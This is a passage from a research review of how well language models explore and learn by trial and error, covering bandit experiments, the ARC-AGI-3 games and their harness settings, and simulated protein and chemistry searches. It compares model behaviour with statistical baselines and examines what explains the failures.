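Under these definitions, the 87% is weak evidence that the model could carry out UCB. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy action and the optimal action are the same, so all of the greedy mistakes must have happened while some button was still untried. In those rounds, a calculation counted as correct if it ranked an untried button first, which takes no arithmetic.

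The printed example also suggests that the mistake happened in the reasoning rather than between the reasoning and the action. The model gave blue a value of 1.17 (it should have been about 1.58), green 1.47 and every other button infinity, with a note that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and chose green, even though it had just listed the other buttons' values as infinite.

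*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) tested how strongly a model's written reasoning controls its action. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model, had to cross a grid, pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole map at every step, so the model didn't need to explore. The researchers cut off its reasoning partway, added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, and made it answer immediately.

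When the model had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested action. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the action in only 9.6% of cases. In this setting, then, a wrong statement in the reasoning can be enough to produce a wrong action. Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size.

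Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between belief and action directly. They trained small classifiers to read the agent's location, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the model's activations. This gave a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. They then inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state, written $g(s)$. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the gap is

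$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big],$$

the expected value lost by taking $a$ instead of the best action given those beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the classifiers' accuracy at locating the agent fell from 35% to 13%. This suggests that reasoning brought the actions closer to the beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's actions without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Errors in these values may therefore explain some of the larger gap without reasoning.

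Direct questions about the map similarly showed that the model usually changed its preferred action without correcting a fact. Its preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, and in only 14 of those cases did any of its answers about the current situation change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the gap most directly, by letting a program act on the models' answers. It mainly studied fast models that pick an action from a list in a single pass without writing anything, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. In each of 1,200 constructed situations, a history established eight yes-or-no facts, four of which mattered. The correct action was the one given by the first of four rules whose condition held, or a default if none did.

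| What the model received | JEV, a fast commercial model | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The history | 79% correct | 93% correct |
| The history and its own answers about the facts | 97% | 93% |
| The facts alone | 100% | 100% |

A program that applied the rules to JEV's answers was right 99.6% of the time. JEV could find the facts and could apply the rules, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. In half of its errors, JEV applied a later rule whose condition also held, and in most of the others it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

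GPT-6.1, by contrast, had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of the others involved a misreading. Its answers repeated such misreadings. For explicit rules, reasoning before acting seems to close most of the gap.

Li and colleagues also tested 19,663 situations from more realistic tasks, including household simulators and customer service. GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in 10.5% of the situations where it answered every factual question correctly, and in 30% of those where it got at least one wrong. It had answered every question correctly in 85% of the cases where it chose a wrong action, which appears to contradict the previous paragraph. But it answered every question correctly in 94% of all situations, so most of its wrong actions would occur in those situations even if its answers and actions were unrelated.

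When Li and colleagues checked each action by looking ahead to the end of the task, they also found that 34% of GPT-6.1's apparent errors in one simulator were optimal choices, as were 64% in another and 96% in a third.

The factual questions also left out part of what a decision required, so a model that answers them all correctly may still lack a plan. In the household simulator ALFWorld, adding facts chosen for the decision raised JEV's accuracy by 5 points, while adding the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16.

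### The meaning of words

An ordinary bandit algorithm uses an arm's name only to tell it apart from the others. Schmied and colleagues found that names affect how much Gemma 2 explores. When they replaced the colored buttons with numbered arms, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the ten arms instead of 65%.

Austin and colleagues tested this explanation more thoroughly with their noiseless three-armed bandits. Always choosing the 25-point arm instead of the 75-point arm lost 500 points over a ten-round run. UCB tried each arm once and then kept choosing the best, which lost 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, so its regret is 75/500 = 0.15. The table shows regret when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem, with the labels "Highest" and "Lowest" correct or swapped.

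| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings as labels | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Correct rank labels | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Misleading rank labels | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Misleading labels, with a warning | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Misleading labels, with a warning and an instruction to explore | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Misleading labels, with negative rewards | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

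With misleading labels, Qwen3 tried an average of only 1.7 of the three arms per run. It mostly failed to collect evidence that another arm was better, rather than ignoring such evidence.

Trusting a label can be reasonable. A player who always picks the arm labeled "Highest" has a regret of 0 if the labels are right and 1 if they are reversed, while a player who tries every arm has a regret of 0.15 in both cases. Always trusting the labels is better if they are reversed less than 15% of the time, and people rarely label the worst option "Highest".

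Vaguer words should influence the models' choices less, and they did, but they still had an effect. When the worst arm had a flattering name such as "Phenomenal" and the best arm had an insulting one such as "Repulsive", regret was 0.29 for Qwen3 and 0.51 for OLMo, while Gemini's stayed at 0.15.

The effect of negative rewards is harder to defend. Austin and colleagues changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75, keeping the differences between the arms the same. But Qwen3 then tried all three arms in every run, and the misleading labels did almost no harm.

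In a follow-up test, Austin and colleagues forced the models' first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing story with real item names. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned from text what rewards usually look like, so they treat a positive number as satisfactory and a negative one as a reason to try something else. The experiment does not show whether this explanation is correct.

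Warning the models about the labels sometimes made their choices worse, even when the labels were wrong. In the farming story, where the worst field was called "Productive Grassland", the warning raised Qwen3's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. Adding "Make sure to explore" had a more consistent effect because it specified what to do.

Gemini's robustness also has limits. With five arms instead of three, its regret under misleading rank labels rose to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the arms on average. In one clothing run, it had to recommend a shirt for a cold climate. A T-shirt had scored 50 and a flannel shirt 25, and Gemini had never tried the tank top, which would have scored 75. Gemini wrote that it needed to explore, but it ruled out the tank top as unsuitable for cold weather and chose the flannel shirt again because it should suit the climate better. The flannel shirt's low score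 was already a sign that the usual rule of warm clothes for cold weather didn't apply.

Austin and colleagues limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini. The labels affected Gemini less, which may be because it is a better model or because it could reason for longer.

### Haste

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studies Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 1.3% of the possible combinations produce anything. A combination always gives the same result, so one try is enough to learn what it does.

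In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B found 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 177. The 29,493 human players found 42 on average within their first 500 attempts, but they made only about 159 attempts each, so the comparison favors the models.

Pan and colleagues compared two reasons a player might choose an element: the player has rarely used it (uncertainty), or it is likely to open up many further combinations (which they call empowerment). For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People's choices reflected both. The choices of GPT-4o and the Llama models depended on uncertainty and hardly at all on empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made GPT-4o and the Llama models try more unfamiliar elements but did not make them favor useful ones.

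To find out why, Pan and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text in 80 successive layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a layer's activity into separate features. The feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. They concluded that the model decides before it has processed empowerment.

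The evidence that the model decides in layer 1 is only correlational, and one of the paper's experiments counts against it. Switching off the empowerment feature made the model's choices depend even less on empowerment. The feature must therefore have influenced the choices, which is hard to explain if the model had already decided. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test was uninformative.

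The success of o1 fits the idea that models choose badly because they decide too quickly, since o1 reasons at length before answering. But o1 was also trained differently from the other models, and its training data may have included some of the game's recipes, which are available online.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* runs a better test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model while holding the prompt constant. It uses OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025, and distinguishes between two kinds of exploration that people use. Random exploration makes every choice less predictable, while directed exploration favors the options a player knows least about.

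The first task had two arms with fixed mean rewards and lasted ten rounds. The means typically differed by about 11 points, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 3, so trying each arm once was usually enough to tell them apart. With reasoning switched on, the models did more directed exploration and reached roughly human levels of both directed and random exploration.

The second, harder task had four arms whose means drifted over 300 rounds. Apart from random changes, each mean moved halfway back to its long-run average of 50 about every 42 rounds, so a player had to keep retrying arms that had looked bad earlier. Reasoning reduced the models' regret, in some cases to a human level, but their directed exploration remained less effective. The 31 human participants had lower regret than both the models and the standard algorithms.

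In the grid experiments of Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a model that writes more doesn't always take longer to decide.

Newer models show a similar gap between how well they use evidence and how well they gather it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red 50% of the time. Players tested buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then had to name the unusual one. Tests earned nothing, so players had no immediate reward to pursue.

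This design can separate two kinds of loss. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner, given each player's test results, would have named the right button. The loss from poor testing is the best achievable score minus this figure, and the loss from poor use of the results is this figure minus the player's actual score.

Across eight models, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of the results by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor testing by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing tests.

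The best strategy in this task is to keep testing whichever available button is most likely to be the unusual one, so greediness can't explain the poor testing. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its tests almost independently of the results so far, but it followed the evidence much more closely when extended reasoning was on. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the testing rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision, yet its testing benefited less than its final decision did. A simple lack of thinking therefore doesn't explain why testing improved so little.

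## Can models learn an unfamiliar task by trial and error?

In a bandit problem, the player knows the options and the goal, but in an unfamiliar task, a learner may have to discover both what its actions do and what counts as success. During 2026, the strongest models went from almost complete failure at games that require this to playing them more efficiently than people. That year, researchers also let models run a small number of simulated laboratory experiments and found that the models often used them poorly.

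Noise explains only part of the difference. A laboratory reading can be wrong, whereas the games respond to an action in the same way every time. But some of the wasteful behavior continues when researchers remove the noise, and the model that mastered the games is not one of those that wasted experiments.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test of general intelligence for AI, a set of 135 handmade games. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from text would help little. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who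 tried it finished every level on the first attempt.

Each game is roughly a Markov decision process whose transitions and rewards the player doesn't know. The only reward is for finishing a level. Because the rules are deterministic, a player who has seen a key rotate an object doesn't need to keep pressing it to estimate its average effect. The games are difficult because there are so many possible action sequences. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

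The score rewards players for needing few actions. If a model finishes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$ (roughly the median among people who finished it), the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for a level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but a run ends at five times the baseline, where the score is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The total score is the average over all games. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

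### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table shows scores on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. All scores come from the foundation's standard testing software.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
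| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A model would score 0.5% if it finished the first level at human speed in about one of every 13 five-level games and completed no other levels. The first levels are deliberately easy, so the March models had learned almost nothing about how the games work.

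ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how the spring models failed, based on 160 recorded runs and the models' written reasoning. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined them to reproduce the picture shown in the corner. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. This resembles the effect of misleading labels in bandits, where familiar words led the models to choose bad arms.

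Sometimes a model won a level without working out why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The reward reinforced this theory, which hurt the model on the second level, where it had to push objects into place. It kept clicking on the targets instead and never recovered.

Progress after that was quick. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long task. In the second setup, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

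ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even once they could win. The recorded runs suggest why this didn't happen. Astra wrote compact, algebra-like notes with the coordinates of objects, the effect of each control, and the order of its planned steps. Once it had the rules right, it could plan a route in its notes and use few actions in the game. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

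This is strong evidence that a model can learn a new task from the results of its own actions. The weights don't change during a game, and the prompt doesn't contain the rules, so most of what Astra knew about a game's rules by the last level must have come from playing it. The 99.9% run was expensive, though. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

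It is less certain that Astra had no relevant practice. Twenty-five games have been public since the spring, and a developer could train a model on imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that something similar happened with the two earlier ARC tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' color code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation made the unpublished games different from the public ones to limit this effect, but scores alone can't show that a model had no training on similar games.

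### What the testing software changed

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, and the dispute over which harness is the proper test began with an earlier model.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in two ways. OpenAI's models think in private before they reply, and the harness discarded this thinking after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 frames, while a single late level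 can take a person 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's private reasoning in the conversation (retained reasoning) and replacing an overlong record with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning (compaction). With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

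The foundation had chosen a plain harness because it wants to measure a model's general ability, and people can build much of their own intelligence into a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A common harness also makes it possible to compare models from different companies. The foundation gave this second reason when it defended its scores against OpenAI's, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

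The Duke example is a good argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games and are the ones it uses in its own products. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems. The need for fair comparison is a stronger objection to using these settings, since each company's features differ and outsiders can't inspect the private reasoning that a harness retains. The foundation now reports the two results separately.

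The harness that keeps more of the history is the better test of whether a model can act as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because no algorithm can use history that the software has deleted. Compaction summarizes the history, as the tables of averages did in the bandit studies. But in those studies a researcher decided which numbers mattered for the problem, whereas with compaction nobody specifies what is worth remembering about a game.

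Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show how much depends on the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the provider's harness, Astra did almost as well with reasoning set to "none" as with the highest setting. With the standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct its understanding on every turn. Oddly, though, performance dropped from "none" to "low". This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while at "low" some of that reasoning becomes private and the harness discards it.

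### Sixty noisy measurements

One surprising result is enough to refute a theory in a deterministic game, but in a laboratory it may just be an error, and the only way to find out is to run another test.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built Wellocate, a simulated search for a good protein, to study how models make this choice. A candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, which gives 160,000 possibilities. Each has a true value that the model never sees. The model starts with the value of one working candidate and has 15 rounds with four test slots each, or 60 measurements in total.

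1. The model sees the full record of its past orders and readings, and orders four candidates. It may order the same one again.
2. The program rejects any candidate outside the top 7%, which stands for proteins that don't work at all, and asks for a replacement. After three rejected replacements the slot is lost.
3. About 15% of the accepted orders fail at random and return nothing.
4. The others return the true value plus an error whose standard deviation is 7.3% of that value.

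After the last round, the model names one candidate, and the score is that candidate's true value. Testing a poor candidate uses up a slot but carries no other penalty, so the score doesn't measure regret. The model has to divide the slots between exploring new candidates and confirming promising ones.

Confirming which candidate is better takes repeated readings. Suppose two candidates have true values of 8.0 and 7.7. After one reading each, the worse one looks better about 36% of the time. Four readings each would reduce this to about 23%, but would use six extra slots, a tenth of the budget. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the untested candidates are likely to be.

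Karim and Keon used three sets of true values, which they call landscapes. One, the grid, is computer-generated. The other two come from laboratory measurements of nearly every variant at four positions in two real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the proteins' letters so that models couldn't answer from memory. Without the scrambling, Claude Opus 4.7 ordered GB1's best variant in the first round in 11 of 20 campaigns.

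Karim and Keon compared the language models with three simple rules. The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The informed rule does the same but also has information on which candidates the program would reject. The model-guided rule estimates how much each letter adds to the value and tests the candidates with the highest predicted totals. It re-tests a leading candidate in most rounds and the top four at the end. Karim and Keon chose the best number of re-tests for the guessing and informed rules on each landscape after seeing the results, an advantage the language models didn't have.

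The table shows the share of slots each player spent on candidates it had already ordered, and the average true value of its final pick. The best possible value on each landscape is 8.76.

| Player | Grid: re-tests | Grid: pick | GB1: re-tests | GB1: pick | PhoQ: re-tests | PhoQ: pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
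| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

On the grid, every model picked a worse candidate than the guessing rule. The differences look small because the starting candidate is already worth 6.87. The guessing rule covered 53% of the distance from that starting value to the best possible value, and the models covered between 40% and 47%.

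The differences on GB1 are very large. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates with their 60 measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the guessing rule. Its average was slightly higher, but it ended 12 of its 30 campaigns with the same candidate, and its lead disappears when the model and the rule face the same random errors. Its lead on PhoQ is uncertain for similar reasons.

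Re-testing is more useful on the grid because the best candidates there are close in value. The ten best fall within a range of about a third of a standard deviation of the measurement error. The ten best span about three standard deviations on GB1 and almost seven on PhoQ, so a single reading rarely puts them in the wrong order.

Karim and Keon divide each model's shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate in the landscape and the best one the model tested. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it tested and its final pick. On the grid, the guessing rule lost 0.67 through exploration and 0.23 through selection. The three heavy re-testers lost 0.94 to 1.04 through exploration but at most 0.12 through selection, so they chose well from a poor set. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but lost 0.38 through selection. In 78%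 of its campaigns, it had tested its final pick only once.

Karim and Keon describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as relying too much on single readings. However, the prompt in the main experiment didn't mention measurement error, and a model that rarely orders the same candidate twice gets little evidence that readings vary. This failure may therefore reflect missing information as much as poor judgment.

A low share of re-tests isn't necessarily a problem either. Karim and Keon also trained a small neural network from scratch by reinforcement learning on other generated landscapes. On the campaigns that Gemini 3.1 Pro had played, the network used about 10% of its slots for re-tests, a smaller share than Gemini, and its picks averaged 7.87, compared with 7.69 for Gemini's.

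They also replayed Gemini's grid campaigns using the final round to re-test its top three candidates, but this recovered only 23% of the selection loss. By then Gemini had dozens of candidates with a single reading each, too many to sort out with four slots.

### Why three models kept re-testing

Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the heavy re-testing. For each, they gave the models an aid that should reduce re-testing if the explanation is right. The ledger lists every tested candidate with its number of readings, average and standard error, in case the models were losing track of their results. The landscape note explains how a candidate's value depends on its letters and that good candidates tend to be neighbors, in case the models didn't know where to look. The menu lists ten untried candidates close to the model's best ones, ranked by a simple statistical model, in case the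 models were running out of ideas. The table shows how much each aid changed the re-testing share on the grid, in percentage points.

| Aid | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | +4.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Landscape note | −4.7 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Menu | −18.2 | −26.2 | −31.4 |

The ledger is the same kind of summary GPT-4 had when it succeeded on bandits, but it made almost no difference in Wellocate. A bandit summary covers every arm, while the ledger covers only what the model has already tested, and the hard part of Wellocate is thinking of something new to try.

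Only the Menu had a large effect. On GB1, it raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units, which closed most of the gap to the guessing rule. On the grid, the benefit was much smaller. Both models found better candidates but chose less well among them, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Karim and Keon conclude that the heavy re-testers run short of candidates worth trying. The result fits that explanation, but the Menu also does some of the exploring, because a program picks and ranks the candidates. A list of ten names may also prompt a model to choose from it even if the model has ideas of its own. Knowing which direction to search in was not enough, since the landscape note gave the models that information and their behavior barely changed.

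When Karim and Keon made rejections free, the same three models still used at least 75% of their slots for re-tests, so the risk of losing slots to rejected candidates does not seem to be a better explanation. That risk did exist on the grid, where about 26% of a good candidate's neighbors are acceptable and four random guesses in a row would all fail about 30% of the time.

Noise doesn't fully explain the repeats either. Repeating a test gives no new information when readings are exact, yet the three models still used between 52% and 98% of their later slots for repeats across 15 combinations of model and prompt. They didn't know those readings were exact. But in a separate one-round test, the prompt told them so, and Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 still used 24%, 45% and 56% of their orders for repeats. With noisy readings, the figures were 62%, 95% and 94%. The models repeat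 tests more when readings are noisy, but they also repeat them for some other reason. Schmied and colleagues saw a small model copy whichever action appeared most often in its history. These models may be doing something similar, but Karim and Keon didn't test for it.

The most serious limitation is that the three models that re-tested heavily ran with reasoning turned off, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their lowest setting. Karim and Keon partially checked the effect of this by running Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with medium reasoning. Re-testing fell by 7 to 12 points and the models tried more candidates, but their final picks got worse by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the new candidates were poorer. A little reasoning is therefore unlikely to have fixed these two models' performance. The check is much weaker evidence about GPT-6.1 Sol, which nobody in the study tested at a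 higher setting.

### Intending to explore

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) did turn reasoning on. It used seven datasets from protein engineering, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials, catalysts and short peptides. In each run, the model had ten rounds and 30 to 100 tests to find the best combinations of ingredients or building blocks. The results came from a table of past measurements, so testing a candidate twice would have given the same number.

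The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each ran without reasoning, with reasoning, and as an agent that could also call the software used as the baseline. This software fitted a statistical model to the results so far and recommended candidates, either those with the highest predicted values or those that balanced value against uncertainty. One version of the prompts used the real chemical names, another replaced the names but kept the chemical properties, and a third disguised everything as unrelated objects such as cars and birds.

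No setup clearly beat the average of the statistical methods across the seven datasets. With the real names, the models beat the best statistical method on two of them, the solar-cell materials and the peptides. Compared with the disguised version, chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra round of tests on average, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true benefit could be zero. Sometimes the knowledge hurt performance. In one of the reactions, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst), with or without reasoning or tools.

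Akke and colleagues had another language model read the models' written reasoning and rate how strongly each step aimed at exploration. Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning texts, and the models usually selected the items that their reasoning had identified for exploration. The researchers then measured how exploratory the selections were. One measure, novelty, is the share of a candidate's components that differ from the most similar candidate already tested. For example, a protein variant with four positions that differs from the most similar tested variant at one position has a novelty of 1/4.

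For models that reasoned without the tool, a stronger intention to explore was not associated with greater novelty or with choosing rarer components, and was only weakly associated with trying components for the first time. The models stayed closer to what they had already tested than any statistical method except one that changes a single component at a time, and reasoning made them stay closer still. Telling them to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed none of the exploration measures.

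Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence, because the models try to explore but don't recognize which candidates would be informative. They trace it to the list of past results in the prompt, which seems to anchor the models' proposals. They also discuss an earlier finding by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) that shuffling the past results made little difference to performance. Anchoring may also explain this finding, because the shuffled prompt still contains the same candidates, and a model that searches near them would search in the same places.

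The statistical tool closed about half of the gap between the reasoning models and the uncertainty-seeking methods, and the models' intentions began to match what they did. When the researchers also removed the list of past results, the agents explored about as much as Thompson sampling. Some of this improvement comes from the tool, because an agent without the list depends on it for information about past tests and can explore by choosing a setting that makes the tool find uncertain candidates. The result is therefore not direct evidence that the list causes the problem. Removing the list had mixed effects on scores, and these were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

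### What separates the successes from the failures?

The three sets of results differ in several ways at once.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Wellocate | Biochemical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does repeating a test give the same result? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning | None to maximum | Off or minimal, with a partial check at medium | Off, and on |
| Kept between turns | Notes, or notes and private reasoning | Orders and readings | Past results |
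| Newest model tested | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.4 |
| Feedback from one action | A full picture of the game | One number or a failure | One number |

In the biochemical study, models explored poorly even though the feedback was exact, at least in the sense that repeating a trial would have given them no new information. This is enough to reject the simplest account, that models explore well when feedback is exact and badly when it is noisy.

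The difference between model generations is a more serious confound. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in Wellocate, but both also scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.4 failed to beat the statistical methods on the biochemical datasets and scored 0.2% on the games. All three models were weak at the deterministic games as well as the noisy laboratory tasks, so noise may not explain their laboratory failures. Astra, which mastered the games, was not tested in either laboratory study. It beat a standard optimizer on five design tasks in the experiments of Chen, Tan and colleagues, but there it could run code and the scores were exact.

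The best evidence that noise matters comes from comparisons within a single model. GPT-6.1 Sol, which belongs to the same generation as Astra, matched Bayesian optimization in Thomas and colleagues' food experiments when the scores were exact but fell behind when they were noisy. Similarly, in Wellocate it kept up with the guessing rule on the two proteins, where noise rarely changes the ranking of the best candidates, but fell short on the grid, where it often does. It lost on the grid mainly because it explored too little, spending 44% of its slots on re-tests, so the noise seems to have hurt it by making it re-test too much rather than by misleading it. However, the grid also differs from the proteins in other ways, and these results come from only one model at its lowest reasoning setting.

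Memory has a large effect where researchers have isolated it. Astra at maximum effort scored 36 points higher on the same games with a harness that retained its reasoning and summarized its history. In Wellocate, each round began with a fresh call to the model, so no plan carried over. The complete record of 60 orders fits easily into a prompt, so the models didn't lose data, but they may have lost the reasons for their earlier choices. A model that planned to test five new neighbors over the next two rounds would have had to come up with the plan again in the second. Karim and Keon acknowledge that an agent with memory might divide its budget differently, but they didn't test one.

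Reasoning effort explains less than one might expect. With the better harness, Astra scored 96.7% on the games even with reasoning set to none. In the biochemical study, reasoning made the models choose new tests closer to their earlier ones, and in Wellocate it made two models' final picks worse. Guiomar and colleagues had found that more reasoning helped models draw conclusions from evidence much more than it helped them gather it. The laboratory and button results all come from models older than Astra or from reasoning settings below the maximum.

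The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to noise. After every action in a game, the model sees the whole grid, so one action can show what moved, what blocked it and what changed color, whereas a measurement returns one number. The model is also told when it has won a level, but in a search through 160,000 candidates it gets no sign that it has found the best one. Even without noise, a model doing such a search has to judge whether another attempt is worthwhile, which the rules of ARC-AGI-3 never require.

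## Does training supply what prompting does not?

Two of the earliest studies suggested that training might help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that complex problems might require fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen data. Park and colleagues proposed a method for training models directly to lower their regret, but had tried it only on fairly small networks.

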